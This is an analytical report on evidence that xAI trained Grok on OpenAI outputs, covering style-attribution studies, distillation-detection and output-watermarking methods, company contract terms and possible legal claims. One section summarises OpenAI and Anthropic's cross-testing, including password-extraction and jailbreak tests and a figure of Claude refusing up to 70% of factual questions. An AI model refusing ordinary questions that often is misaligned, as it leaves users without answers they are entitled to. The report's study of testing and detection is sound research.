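A model's style is harder to remove than its name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Grok-2, and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each answer. It was 97.1% accurate on answers it hadn't seen. A classifier trained on paraphrases of the answers was still 91.4% accurate.

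The researchers then added a sixth model, Phi-4, and retrained the classifier with one chatbot left out at a time. Each time, the classifier had to assign the missing chatbot's answers to one of the others, with no "none of these" option. It assigned 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT, but it also assigned a large share of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT. These results may only show that ChatGPT's style was the nearest to average.

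In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the classifier only had to tell two chatbots apart. It was wrong 2.3% of the time for Grok and ChatGPT, 1.3% for Grok and DeepSeek, 0.6% for Grok and Gemini, and 0.3% for Grok and Claude. Grok-2 was therefore closest to ChatGPT, though the difference between the ChatGPT and DeepSeek results is only about 20 answers out of 2,000.

A model can pick up another model's style by training on its outputs. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). Those conversations came from a public dataset, so a developer could give its model ChatGPT's style without being an OpenAI customer.

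Even a good match between Grok and GPT wouldn't show which GPT model xAI had used. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a simpler classifier identified the model's family 80.4% of the time but the individual model only 49.6%.

The strongest published result about Grok comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026). The researchers had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models who had written each text. Three of these detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but attributed most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT.

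The detectors did much worse on the other eight companies, including xAI, with 35% right at best. A detector that doesn't recognise a new model may default to a company it knows. Desai and colleagues checked for this in the detectors' stated reasons. When the detectors mistook open-weight models for Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive traits in most cases, which suggests they were defaulting to it. For Grok 4.7, the two Claude detectors cited little or nothing typical of Claude, but several traits of GPT's writing, which the paper describes as hedged and aphoristic. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same resemblance to GPT, even after the researchers removed the dense style that recent models share.

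Grok 4.7's resemblance to GPT seems more likely to come from a specific source of GPT text than from the web in general. The web could still explain some of it, since GPT models probably wrote much of the AI text now online. But that text should make every company's new models resemble GPT, and the detectors classified Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as Claude nearly every time.

A test on prose can also miss distillation. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that xAI trained its coding models on Claude's outputs for months (*Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*). Anthropic cut off xAI's developers in January 2026, and Sherwood News quotes an email in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team to expect "a hit on productivity". According to The Information, xAI's engineers then continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called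 Blackbox AI. If that is right, xAI trained on a large amount of Claude's code, but the detectors found hardly any sign of Claude in Grok 4.7's stories and articles.

### Comparing answers and errors

Another approach is to compare the suspected student's and teacher's answers to the same questions. Shared mistakes should be better evidence than shared correct answers, because there are usually more ways to be wrong. If two unrelated models both miss a four-option question, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. But a misconception common on the web will raise that rate for any two models trained on it.

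Comparing models' wording alone is an unreliable way to detect distillation. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled 19 small models from three known teacher models and tried to identify the teacher of each from four candidates. Overlapping phrases identified the teacher every time when it was a Llama model, a third of the time when it was a Qwen model, and never when it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

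Their own method uses an earlier version of the student for comparison. For a question $x$ and a candidate teacher's answer $y$, they calculate

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(x, y) - \ell_{\text{student}}(x, y)$$

where $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token on the answer. A large $f$ means that the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's text. Suppose the loss on OpenAI's answers falls from 1.20 to 0.90 between two versions of a model, and the loss on Claude's falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The newer version still predicts Claude's answers better, but only because they were easier to begin with. The larger improvement, 0.30 against 0.10, points to OpenAI.

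This method identified the right teacher for all 19 models, and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It was less reliable at determining whether any of the candidates was the teacher. On the 19 models, it was right 83% of the time when the researchers had calibrated it on the same teachers, but only 61% of the time when they had not calibrated it on the teacher being tested.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, did not test Grok. To apply their method, an outsider would need the probabilities that Grok and an earlier version of it assign to chosen texts, and xAI has not released its latest models. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a different method that needs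 the student's parameters but not the teacher's.

Distilled models can also be teachers, which makes the results harder to interpret. When applied to GPT-OSS-120B, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's own model. The researchers had no suitable earlier version to compare it with, and they suspect that R1 and QwQ were themselves distilled from an OpenAI model. Similarly, a test could link Grok to OpenAI even if xAI had trained it only on the outputs of another company's model that was distilled from OpenAI's.

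### Planted marks

The owner of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by marking the model's outputs. In a typical scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine which half of the vocabulary the teacher slightly favours for the next word. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on the text picks up some of the same preference. A model that wasn't trained on marked text would use favoured words about half the time, or about 5,000 times in 10,000 words. If the student uses 5,200, that is four standard deviations above the expected number, and a count that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

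*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by using a stand-in for the student to choose the words that will leave the strongest trace after fine-tuning. The method works on mathematics, dialogue and code even when the owner doesn't know the student's architecture. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a new detector that identified 96% to 100% of the students of four teachers, at a threshold that would also wrongly flag up to one in 20 models that weren't distilled from the teacher. At a much stricter threshold of one in 1,000, it identified 45% of a larger set of students, while an older method identified 1.3%.

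At the looser threshold, a company that tested 100 models that weren't trained on its outputs could expect to flag about five of them by mistake. A rival's model can also pick up the mark without distillation if users post marked text online and the rival's crawler collects it. The test can help with Grok only if OpenAI marked its outputs before xAI trained on them, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that it did.

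### What xAI has disclosed

xAI has fought a law that would make it say more about its training data. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data behind their systems from 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists the use of synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, among the required items. But the law asks only for a high-level summary, so a developer might comply by saying that it used synthetic data without naming the model that wrote it.

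xAI sued to block the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains its two arguments, that the law takes its trade secrets and that it compels speech. xAI called the details of its datasets "highly valuable — and kept secret", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. AI-Radar's *California vs. xAI* reports that xAI lost its request for a preliminary injunction. The case then went to an appeals court, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision before the end of the year. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

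According to PPC Land, xAI argues that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire the same one. That argument can't apply to a dataset of OpenAI's own answers. But any company with valuable data might bring this suit, so the suit is very weak evidence that xAI was hiding distillation.

SpaceX made the first public filing for its share offering in May 2026, three weeks after Musk testified. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) summarises the filing's warnings about xAI, including the risks posed by European and American AI laws and by Grok's sexually explicit "Spicy Mode". These risks would exist regardless of what Grok was trained on.

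The Grok 4.1 announcement is still the most specific thing xAI has published about using other models, but it doesn't name the reward models. Babuschkin's 2023 post is more useful as evidence because it at least names ChatGPT.

### How strong is the case without the testimony?

Grok's training data almost certainly contained some OpenAI text, because xAI conceded it. It is more likely than not that xAI knowingly trained Grok on such text. The 2023 refusals and the style of Grok 4.7 both support this, and the reports about Claude suggest that xAI was willing to do the same with a competitor's model. This evidence gives almost no support to the claim that xAI itself collected answers from OpenAI's API, since training on a public dataset would leave the same traces.

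OpenAI is better placed than any outside researcher to settle that last claim, because it can search its own records for accounts that sent suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes how the company investigates coordinated campaigns. OpenAI does not appear to have published findings about xAI from any such investigation.

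## Is Musk right that AI companies generally do this?

Musk is right that AI companies test their own models against their rivals'. They also use rivals' models as tools, mainly for writing code, though the public cases involve only a few companies. There is much less evidence for his claim to Savitt that AI companies generally distill each other's models. His answer of "Partly" appears to be the only admission by a leading American AI company that it deliberately trained on a direct competitor's outputs.

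### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. It accessed Claude through the public API, but both companies relaxed some safeguards on their models that would have interfered with the tests.

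In one test, OpenAI gave each model a password and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models got perfect scores, as did OpenAI's o3. Claude was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and also found weaknesses, including too much willingness to help with misuse.

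OpenAI described some of Anthropic's results as "external validation", which is close to Musk's phrase. It also said the areas where Anthropic saw room for improvement generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. A rival's tests can therefore influence what a developer works on even if none of the rival's outputs enter the training data.

OpenAI called the exercise "first-of-its-kind", so formal mutual testing was not standard practice. Informal comparison is much more common. xAI published a score that Claude gave Grok 4.1. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors working on Google's Gemini were comparing its answers with Claude's. Google said it compared models' outputs when evaluating Gemini, but denied training Gemini on Anthropic's models.

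The published contracts are less permissive than this practice suggests. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* don't mention benchmarking, but they forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", which might cover a test meant to improve a rival model. Anthropic has said separately that it would let OpenAI keep using Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

xAI's contract was stricter. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 days after Musk called validation "standard practice", forbid business customers to "benchmark any Services". The version from June 2025 had the same clause. By 27 October 2026, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the company that now sells access to Grok, had dropped it from the contract's general restrictions. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) still require customers to follow a separate acceptable-use policy, so the change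 may not amount to full permission. But when Musk testified, his own company's contract forbade something very like what he was calling normal.

### Using a rival's model as a tool

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company had found OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while they were preparing GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

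OpenAI defended its conduct as "industry standard" and called the decision disappointing. According to The American Bazaar, which cites WIRED, OpenAI had connected its internal tools to Claude to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

The two companies seem to have been talking about different activities. OpenAI was defending tests, which Anthropic said it would still allow, while Anthropic was complaining that OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's coding tools. In its quoted reply, OpenAI didn't deny that its engineers used Claude for ordinary programming, so I'd count that use as documented and perhaps half admitted. Neither company said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on Claude's answers.

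The evidence about xAI is clearer because it comes from one of its co-founders, Tony Wu. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI's developers from using Claude in Cursor, a code editor that offers several companies' models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* cites people familiar with the matter who described the block as enforcement of Anthropic's commercial terms. Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, the block was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors".

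In the message, which the journalist Kylie Robison obtained, Wu didn't dispute that xAI's developers had relied on Claude. He saw some good news alongside the lost productivity, because losing Claude would push xAI to develop its own coding products and models, Sherwood News reports.

These cases make it plausible that AI companies often program with whichever model works best, including a rival's, but they don't show how many do. Anthropic's policy against all major competitors doesn't mean that it caught all of them using Claude.

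Using a rival's model as a work tool can also produce training data. If an engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in xAI's software, xAI could save the whole session and train a coding model on it. Anthropic might not be able to tell, but its contract forbids any use of Claude to build a competing product, so it can object without knowing whether xAI trained on the session.

### Training on a rival's outputs

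*Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, a TechCrunch report, says tech workers already widely assumed that American AI companies distilled competitors' models, and treats Musk's answer as confirming one case. Sherwood News had said in January that companies were training on competitors' models to stay ahead.

The belief that AI companies generally distil each other's models is some evidence that they do, because engineers often move between these companies and some of them would know what their former employers did. Still, it is a rumour until somebody names a company and a model.

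The best-known early allegation concerned Google. In March 2023 The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, an AI researcher there, had warned executives that the team working on Google's Bard chatbot was using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. Devlin then left for OpenAI. Google replied that Bard "is not trained on" data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT. Because the denial was in the present tense, it didn't rule out that Google had tried the data and removed it, but nobody has shown that any remained in Bard's training data.

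All the stronger evidence is about xAI. Musk's testimony and the reports about xAI's coding models and Claude make a good case that xAI trained on competitors' outputs, but they're a poor basis for a claim about AI companies in general.

Musk is also a weak witness about the rest of the industry. He had a motive to describe distillation as a general practice, since that made xAI's conduct look ordinary. He could have heard about other companies' methods, because xAI recruited several of its founding engineers from OpenAI and Google, but he named no company and gave no example.

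How much a company stands to gain from distilling may be a better guide to whether it does. A company that is catching up has a much stronger reason to distill than the leader does, but even the leader can be behind in one area, such as coding, and want help there. I would guess that deliberate distillation is fairly common among companies that are behind and occasional among those in front. There isn't much evidence to test this.

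Nearly all AI companies have probably trained on ChatGPT text by accident, because there is so much of it on the web. If Musk meant only that, he was right, but it isn't what people usually mean by distilling a competitor's model.

### Why companies would keep quiet

OpenAI used Musk's answer against his companies within four months. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to the editor and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives two examples of Musk's companies breaking contracts: Twitter's conduct after he bought it, and xAI's conduct, which OpenAI said he had "admitted" under oath.

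Musk hadn't quite admitted that, because he never said how xAI got the outputs. OpenAI's announcement cites his testimony but no OpenAI records of xAI's requests, so it adds little to the evidence that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. But it shows how damaging a vague admission can be. OpenAI also refused to give Cursor any new models, including the upcoming Astra.

The damage to SpaceX was probably modest. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised within hours to provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had blocked xAI's developers from using Claude in Cursor in January, but had since become SpaceX's partner. Companies evidently enforce these rules partly according to who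 their partners are at the time.

An admission can also give the company whose model was distilled evidence for a lawsuit. It makes complaints about Chinese distillation harder to take seriously, and it may worry investors who are paying for a company's ability to build frontier models itself. A company that distills its rivals' models would therefore have good reasons to say nothing, but a company that doesn't might have them too, since a denial leads to questions about what its engineers have done.

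The lack of other admissions is therefore only weak evidence that other companies don't do it. A specific denial like Google's is stronger evidence, because a former employee could expose it as false.

### Distillation with permission

Some companies train on other companies' models openly, and Musk's sentence, taken literally, covers them. Microsoft's "Phi-4 Technical Report" says that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and had a licence to its technology, so this is weak evidence of what competitors do without permission.

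Developers of open-weight models often allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use its outputs to train other models. An American company can run R1 on its own computers and train on as many of its answers as it likes without violating the licence.

American companies also build directly on Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of product launches by prominent US developers that did this. Usually the developer starts from the open model's parameters and trains them further, which is not distillation. This takes more from the original model than training on its answers would, but the model's owner published the parameters for people to use.

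The contracts for closed models also permit some model training. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to develop competing models from its outputs "except for a Permitted Exception". One exception in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) was for models that mainly classify or organise data. For example, a shop could have GPT label 10,000 customer complaints by subject and use the labels to train a small model that sorts new ones. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let customers fine-tune a model inside Anthropic's service if they use the result only there.

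A customer can also negotiate permission. Anthropic's main contract allows training of competing models if Anthropic expressly approves it, and SpaceXSI's allows training on Grok's outputs if the customer's order form says so. These agreements are normally private, so even if researchers proved that one American company's model had learned from another's, they might not know whether the company had permission. There is no sign that xAI had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI's announcement about Cursor implies that it did not.

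### Would common practice excuse it?

If Musk had only meant testing, "standard practice" would be a reasonable defence. AI companies know that rivals test their models, some have run tests together, and Anthropic continued to allow OpenAI access for testing even while cutting off its other uses. Because competitors openly accept this testing, a company that does it isn't taking unfair advantage of them.

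The same defence is much weaker for training. Even if many companies distil each other's models, they prohibit it in their contracts and cut off customers they suspect of it. *Commercial Terms of Service* also states that Anthropic doesn't give up a right by failing to enforce it, so a developer can't assume that Anthropic permits something because it hasn't acted against others who did it. How far a court would enforce such terms is a separate question.

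xAI's own contract makes the defence particularly awkward for Musk. The version of 12 May forbids customers to "distill model behavior" or to train their own AI models on Grok's outputs. The October version forbids training any AI system on them unless the customer's order form allows it. If xAI thought that distilling competitors was a normal and acceptable part of the business, it could have let customers do it to Grok.

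Musk could reply that the only company obeying the rule would fall behind, so it makes sense to want everyone to follow it but to break it while others do. This argument has some merit, but it depends on his claim that other companies are breaking the rule, which is the part with the least evidence. Even if every company broke the rule, the benefit would go mostly to those that are behind, like xAI.

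Musk could also say that OpenAI can't fairly complain, because it trained on text that other people wrote and never agreed to share. He made a similar argument in 2023, when he accused OpenAI of scraping Twitter. OpenAI's complaint may therefore look hypocritical, but that doesn't release xAI from any terms it accepted.

Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, would rather change the rules so that American developers of open-weight models can learn from closed frontier models. In September 2026, as other technology leaders called for action against Chinese distillation, he said he "would do nothing" and suggested "an American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Such a regime would give smaller companies a cheap way to catch up, but it would also reduce what the leading companies earn from the models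 they build. This is a better argument for distillation than saying it is common practice, because the rules would apply openly to everyone and wouldn't depend on who was willing to break a contract.

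## Did xAI break OpenAI's terms, and could OpenAI sue over it?

xAI broke OpenAI's terms if it trained Grok on answers it had collected through an OpenAI account, but Musk's testimony doesn't show that it had an account. OpenAI could bring a claim for breach of contract, though its own contract might limit the damages to whatever xAI had paid for the answers. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have brought a claim.

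### What OpenAI's terms forbid

OpenAI has one contract for individuals, who mostly use ChatGPT, and another for businesses, which mostly use the API. Both forbid customers from using OpenAI's outputs to develop competing models.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individuals, users may not "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The rule has no exceptions. The December 2024 terms had the same sentence (OpenAI, 2024).

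The November 2023 version of the business contract has two exceptions, and OpenAI kept both in the May 2025 version. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's models inside its service, and they may train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. Neither exception covers a chatbot like Grok, which xAI sells to the public.

A small change in the wording of OpenAI's terms could matter for xAI's first models. OpenAI's (2023) terms of 14 March banned using "output from the Services" to develop competing models. Later versions define "Output" as what the service returns in response to the customer's own requests. An account holder who trained a model on ChatGPT conversations strangers had posted online arguably broke the March 2023 rule, but probably not the later one. xAI started in 2023 and conceded that December that it had picked up ChatGPT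 text from the web, so whether that text matters might depend on when xAI collected it.

Other restrictions apply whether or not the user competes with OpenAI. Individuals may not extract outputs automatically, so an engineer who used a script to collect answers through a personal ChatGPT account would break the terms whatever he did with them. Businesses may not carry out "model extraction or stealing attacks". Distillation could count as model extraction, but the phrase is part of a definition of reverse engineering, so xAI could reply that it only imitated the model's answers and never tried to discover how the model worked.

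### How other companies' clauses compare

Other leading AI companies have similar clauses. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using the API to develop models that compete with it, and already did in May 2024.

| Contract | What it forbids | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals, 2026 | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI | None |
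| OpenAI, businesses, May 2025 | Using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Classifiers the customer keeps to itself; fine-tuning inside OpenAI's service |
| Anthropic, businesses | Using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, or helping someone else do so | Anthropic's express approval |
| Google, Gemini API | Using the service to develop models that compete with it | None |
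| xAI, individuals, April 2026 | Distilling the service; using outputs to develop models or services that compete with xAI | None |
| xAI, businesses, October 2026 | Training any AI system on outputs, or letting a third party do so | Permission in the customer's order form |

The last of these is the broadest because it requires permission even for a model that doesn't compete with anyone, such as a shop's in-house tool for sorting complaints. OpenAI's contract would allow that tool.

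OpenAI's business clause applies only to the customer and its end users. It doesn't clearly prohibit a data company from collecting GPT answers and selling them, because the buyer develops the model. Anthropic's clause expressly covers a supplier who helps someone else train a competing model, and xAI's business contract forbids customers from letting any third party train on Grok's outputs.

xAI's ban on distillation was not a response to the trial. An earlier version of its consumer terms already banned using outputs to develop competing models, and in 2025 xAI added distilling by name.

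### Did xAI accept the terms?

To win a breach of contract claim in California, OpenAI would have to prove that it had a contract with xAI, that it did its own part, that xAI broke the contract, and that the breach caused OpenAI a loss. OpenAI did its part by supplying its models' answers. The existence of a contract may be the hardest to prove, because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it.

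If xAI opened a business account, there is little room to dispute that it accepted OpenAI's agreement. A customer accepts the agreement by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form, or using the service. The customer is also responsible for everyone who uses its account, including contractors and affiliates (companies under the same control).

It is less clear whether xAI is bound by terms that an engineer accepted on a personal account. OpenAI's consumer terms require anyone using the service for a company to have authority to accept the terms on its behalf. xAI could argue that the engineer lacked that authority. But under California law, a company can also become bound by accepting the benefits of what its agent did, if it knows the facts. If xAI's managers knew that engineers were collecting answers this way and trained Grok on them anyway, the lack of formal authority would probably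 not protect the company.

If a contractor or data supplier held the account, OpenAI's contract is with them. To hold xAI to it, OpenAI would have to show that they were acting as xAI's agent and not just selling it a dataset. The Information reported that xAI's engineers got some of Claude's outputs through personal accounts and an intermediary, so it's plausible that someone other than xAI held the OpenAI account.

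OpenAI's position is weakest if xAI downloaded the answers from the web. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI’s Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that a user owns the outputs and can publish them under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind people who download them. That seems right under contract law if the downloader never agreed to OpenAI's terms. The user who published the answers would still be bound by his promise not to develop a competing model, but that isn't a promise not to publish.

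### What would count as a breach?

Grok clearly competes with OpenAI's models. Musk told the jury that xAI was "technically competitive" with OpenAI. The clause sets no minimum quantity, so distilling "partly" would be enough to breach it if the outputs came through an account whose terms bound xAI.

The word "develop" is broader than "train", so Musk's remark about validation is less harmless than it sounds. If xAI had a GPT model grade two versions of Grok and then sold the better one, it arguably used OpenAI's outputs to develop Grok, even if no GPT answer entered the training data.

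OpenAI would have trouble applying that reading broadly, though. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, OpenAI defended its own testing of Claude as "industry standard". California courts can consider how an industry uses a word, and they can read an unclear term against the company that wrote it. An arbitrator or judge would probably find that the clause covers rewards that change Grok's parameters but not ordinary testing.

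The exception for classifiers creates another difficulty. Suppose xAI had a GPT model rate 100,000 answers, trained a small internal model to predict the ratings, and used that model to reward Grok. The small model sorts good answers from bad ones and xAI never sold it, so it might fall within the exception. OpenAI would reply that xAI did all this to develop Grok. OpenAI's reading of the clause is more natural, but the text doesn't address this case directly.

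### Could OpenAI use Musk's testimony?

OpenAI could use Musk's answer against xAI even though xAI itself did not testify. The hearsay rule generally prevents a witness from proving a fact by repeating what somebody said out of court. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a litigant use an opposing party's own statements against it, including statements by its agents or employees about matters within their job. Musk ran xAI when he testified, and its model training was part of his job. California's rule is a little narrower because the speaker needs authority to speak for the company, but a chief executive would normally have that authority.

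The rule doesn't require first-hand knowledge, so a court could admit Musk's answer as evidence even if he knew only roughly what his engineers had done. But his limited knowledge would be a good reason to give the answer less weight.

xAI would still be free to contradict him. It could call an engineer to explain that "partly" referred to testing, or to a public dataset. Only a formal concession in the same case, such as a fact that xAI admits in its written answer to a complaint, would normally stop it from arguing the point.

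Musk's testimony is good evidence that xAI used OpenAI's outputs, but it doesn't show who accepted OpenAI's terms and shows almost nothing about what OpenAI lost. That evidence would have to come from xAI's documents or from OpenAI's account records, such as payments, email addresses and the volume of requests.

OpenAI may have deleted some of those records. Under its 2023 business terms, it promised to delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law required otherwise. By May 2025 it had reserved the right to keep content that broke its restrictions. If xAI had an account in 2023 and closed it soon afterwards, OpenAI might still have the billing records but not the prompts and responses.

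### How much could OpenAI recover?

To win more than a nominal sum under California law, OpenAI would have to show what the breach cost it. xAI would have paid for the answers like any other customer, so OpenAI's loss would be the business it missed out on because distillation had made Grok better. OpenAI would need to separate the customers who chose Grok for that reason from those who chose it because it's built into X or because they like Musk. Nobody has published a measurement of how much OpenAI's outputs improved Grok, so any figure would depend heavily on expert guesses.

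The business contract also caps what either side can owe the other at the amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the event that caused the liability. If xAI had bought only the $16,000 worth of answers in the earlier example of what distillation costs, OpenAI could recover at most $16,000. The contract exempts breaches of OpenAI's restrictions from a separate ban on claiming lost profits, but not from the cap. The *OpenAI Business Terms* page of ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' contracts, indicates that the cap was still in place in 2026.

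The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so OpenAI would presumably argue that xAI knew about the clause and ignored it. xAI forbids its own customers to distill Grok, which would help OpenAI show that xAI had reason to expect a similar rule. xAI could answer that a deliberate breach of contract isn't automatically misconduct, because companies sometimes choose to break a contract and pay damages. OpenAI couldn't easily argue that the cap itself is illegal, because California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that companies can limit their liability for a pure breach of contract, though not for wilful injury.

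The consumer contract is riskier for xAI because its damages cap protects only OpenAI. If an engineer's personal account bound xAI to its terms, the contract would not limit the damages xAI could owe.

Most of the dispute would be handled in private. Both contracts require the two sides to try to settle for 60 days and then go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a judge. OpenAI can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", which includes ordering xAI to stop collecting more answers. But OpenAI would probably have to ask the arbitrator for an order to withdraw a version of Grok already trained on those answers.

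### Is it too late?

The deadline for suing isn't a serious obstacle yet. California gives a party four years to sue for breach of a written contract, normally counted from the breach. xAI began in 2023, so a claim about its earliest training would expire during 2027, and claims about later versions of Grok would expire later.

Courts sometimes start the limitations period later if the breach was hard to discover. But OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a breach until Musk testified, because in December 2023 it publicly joked about Grok citing OpenAI's policy.

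### Does copyright law displace the clause?

Federal copyright law overrides some claims under state law, and contract law is state law. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state claims to rights equivalent to copyright. A court can also reject a state claim because it would interfere with Congress's goals.

That second kind of displacement defeated most of X Corp.'s case in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Bright Data collects public web pages and sells the data, and X sued it for scraping posts in breach of X's terms. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claims in May 2024. X's users own their posts and X has only a licence, but it wanted to decide who could copy the posts and to charge for copying. Alsup thought this would create a "private copyright system" alongside the real one. He dismissed X's claims about access to its systems separately, because X hadn't plausibly alleged any harm to them.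 That November he let X try again with claims about strain on its servers, but not with claims about copying and selling public posts.

xAI could say that OpenAI has an even weaker claim to its text than X had. OpenAI assigns whatever rights it has in an output to the customer, so it would be using a contract to control text that it has given away.

But unlike public posts, OpenAI's answers go to customers who request them and agree to a condition in return. The clause also doesn't prevent copying. Customers can print, publish or sell the answers, but they can't use them to build a rival model.

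An older Ninth Circuit case, *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), is closer to OpenAI's situation. Altera made programmable chips and supplied software that produced a file for programming them. Its licence let customers use the software only with Altera's chips. Clear Logic got customers to hand over the files and used them to make cheaper competing chips. Altera sued Clear Logic, which had not signed the licence, for interfering with the customers' contracts. The court held that copyright law did not displace Altera's claims, because they concerned how customers used the software's output, not the copying of the software itself. OpenAI might be able to bring a similar claim if xAI had persuaded a supplier to break OpenAI's terms.

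OpenAI probably has the stronger argument in California because of *Altera*. That case isn't decisive, because the Ninth Circuit was considering the Copyright Act's express rule, while Alsup relied on a conflict with the Act's purposes. Courts elsewhere might be less sympathetic to OpenAI. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics website, against Google for copying its transcriptions. No court appears to have ruled on a competing-model clause since *Bright Data*, and an arbitrator's ruling would bind only the parties.

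The argument would put both companies in awkward positions. X and xAI belong to the same group, so xAI would be relying on a ruling that X lost. Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune*, reports that X's developer terms have forbidden training foundation or frontier models on its content since June 2025. If xAI persuaded a court that contracts can't control training, X might be unable to enforce that ban. If OpenAI won instead, a ruling that contracts can forbid training would help any website whose terms contain such a ban, and OpenAI has trained on large amounts of other people's writing.

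### Does the clause unfairly restrain competition?

The main objection to competing-model clauses is that they stop customers from competing with their supplier. Language models are general tools, useful for writing code, checking data and explaining research. If all the leading companies forbid customers to use their models to build rivals, a newcomer to the industry has to work without its best tools.

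Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful business, with a few exceptions. Courts apply this rule strictly to employment contracts. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that restraints between businesses are illegal only if they harm competition more than they help it.

OpenAI would reply that the clause protects the investment that makes competition worthwhile, because companies have less reason to develop a model's abilities if a rival can buy them for a tiny fraction of the development cost. Customers can also still build a competing model without OpenAI's outputs, by paying people to write examples or by using open-weight models whose licences allow it.

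This reply works well against xAI, which has enormous computing power and billions of dollars to spend. The many witnesses at the trial who described intense competition in AI also help OpenAI. The objection is stronger for a small developer that can't afford to create its own training data, and stronger still if OpenAI reads "develop" to include ordinary programming help. A court could well enforce the clause against distillation but refuse to enforce it against a rival's engineer who asks ChatGPT to fix a bug.

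### What has OpenAI done about it?

OpenAI can act without suing. It can suspend a business customer that breaks its restrictions, without notice where that is reasonably necessary, or end the contract if the customer doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days. It can close a personal account if it decides that the user broke the terms or could harm OpenAI. Closing accounts is quick and doesn't require proof of loss. But it doesn't remove what a model has already learned, and a company can open new accounts under other names.

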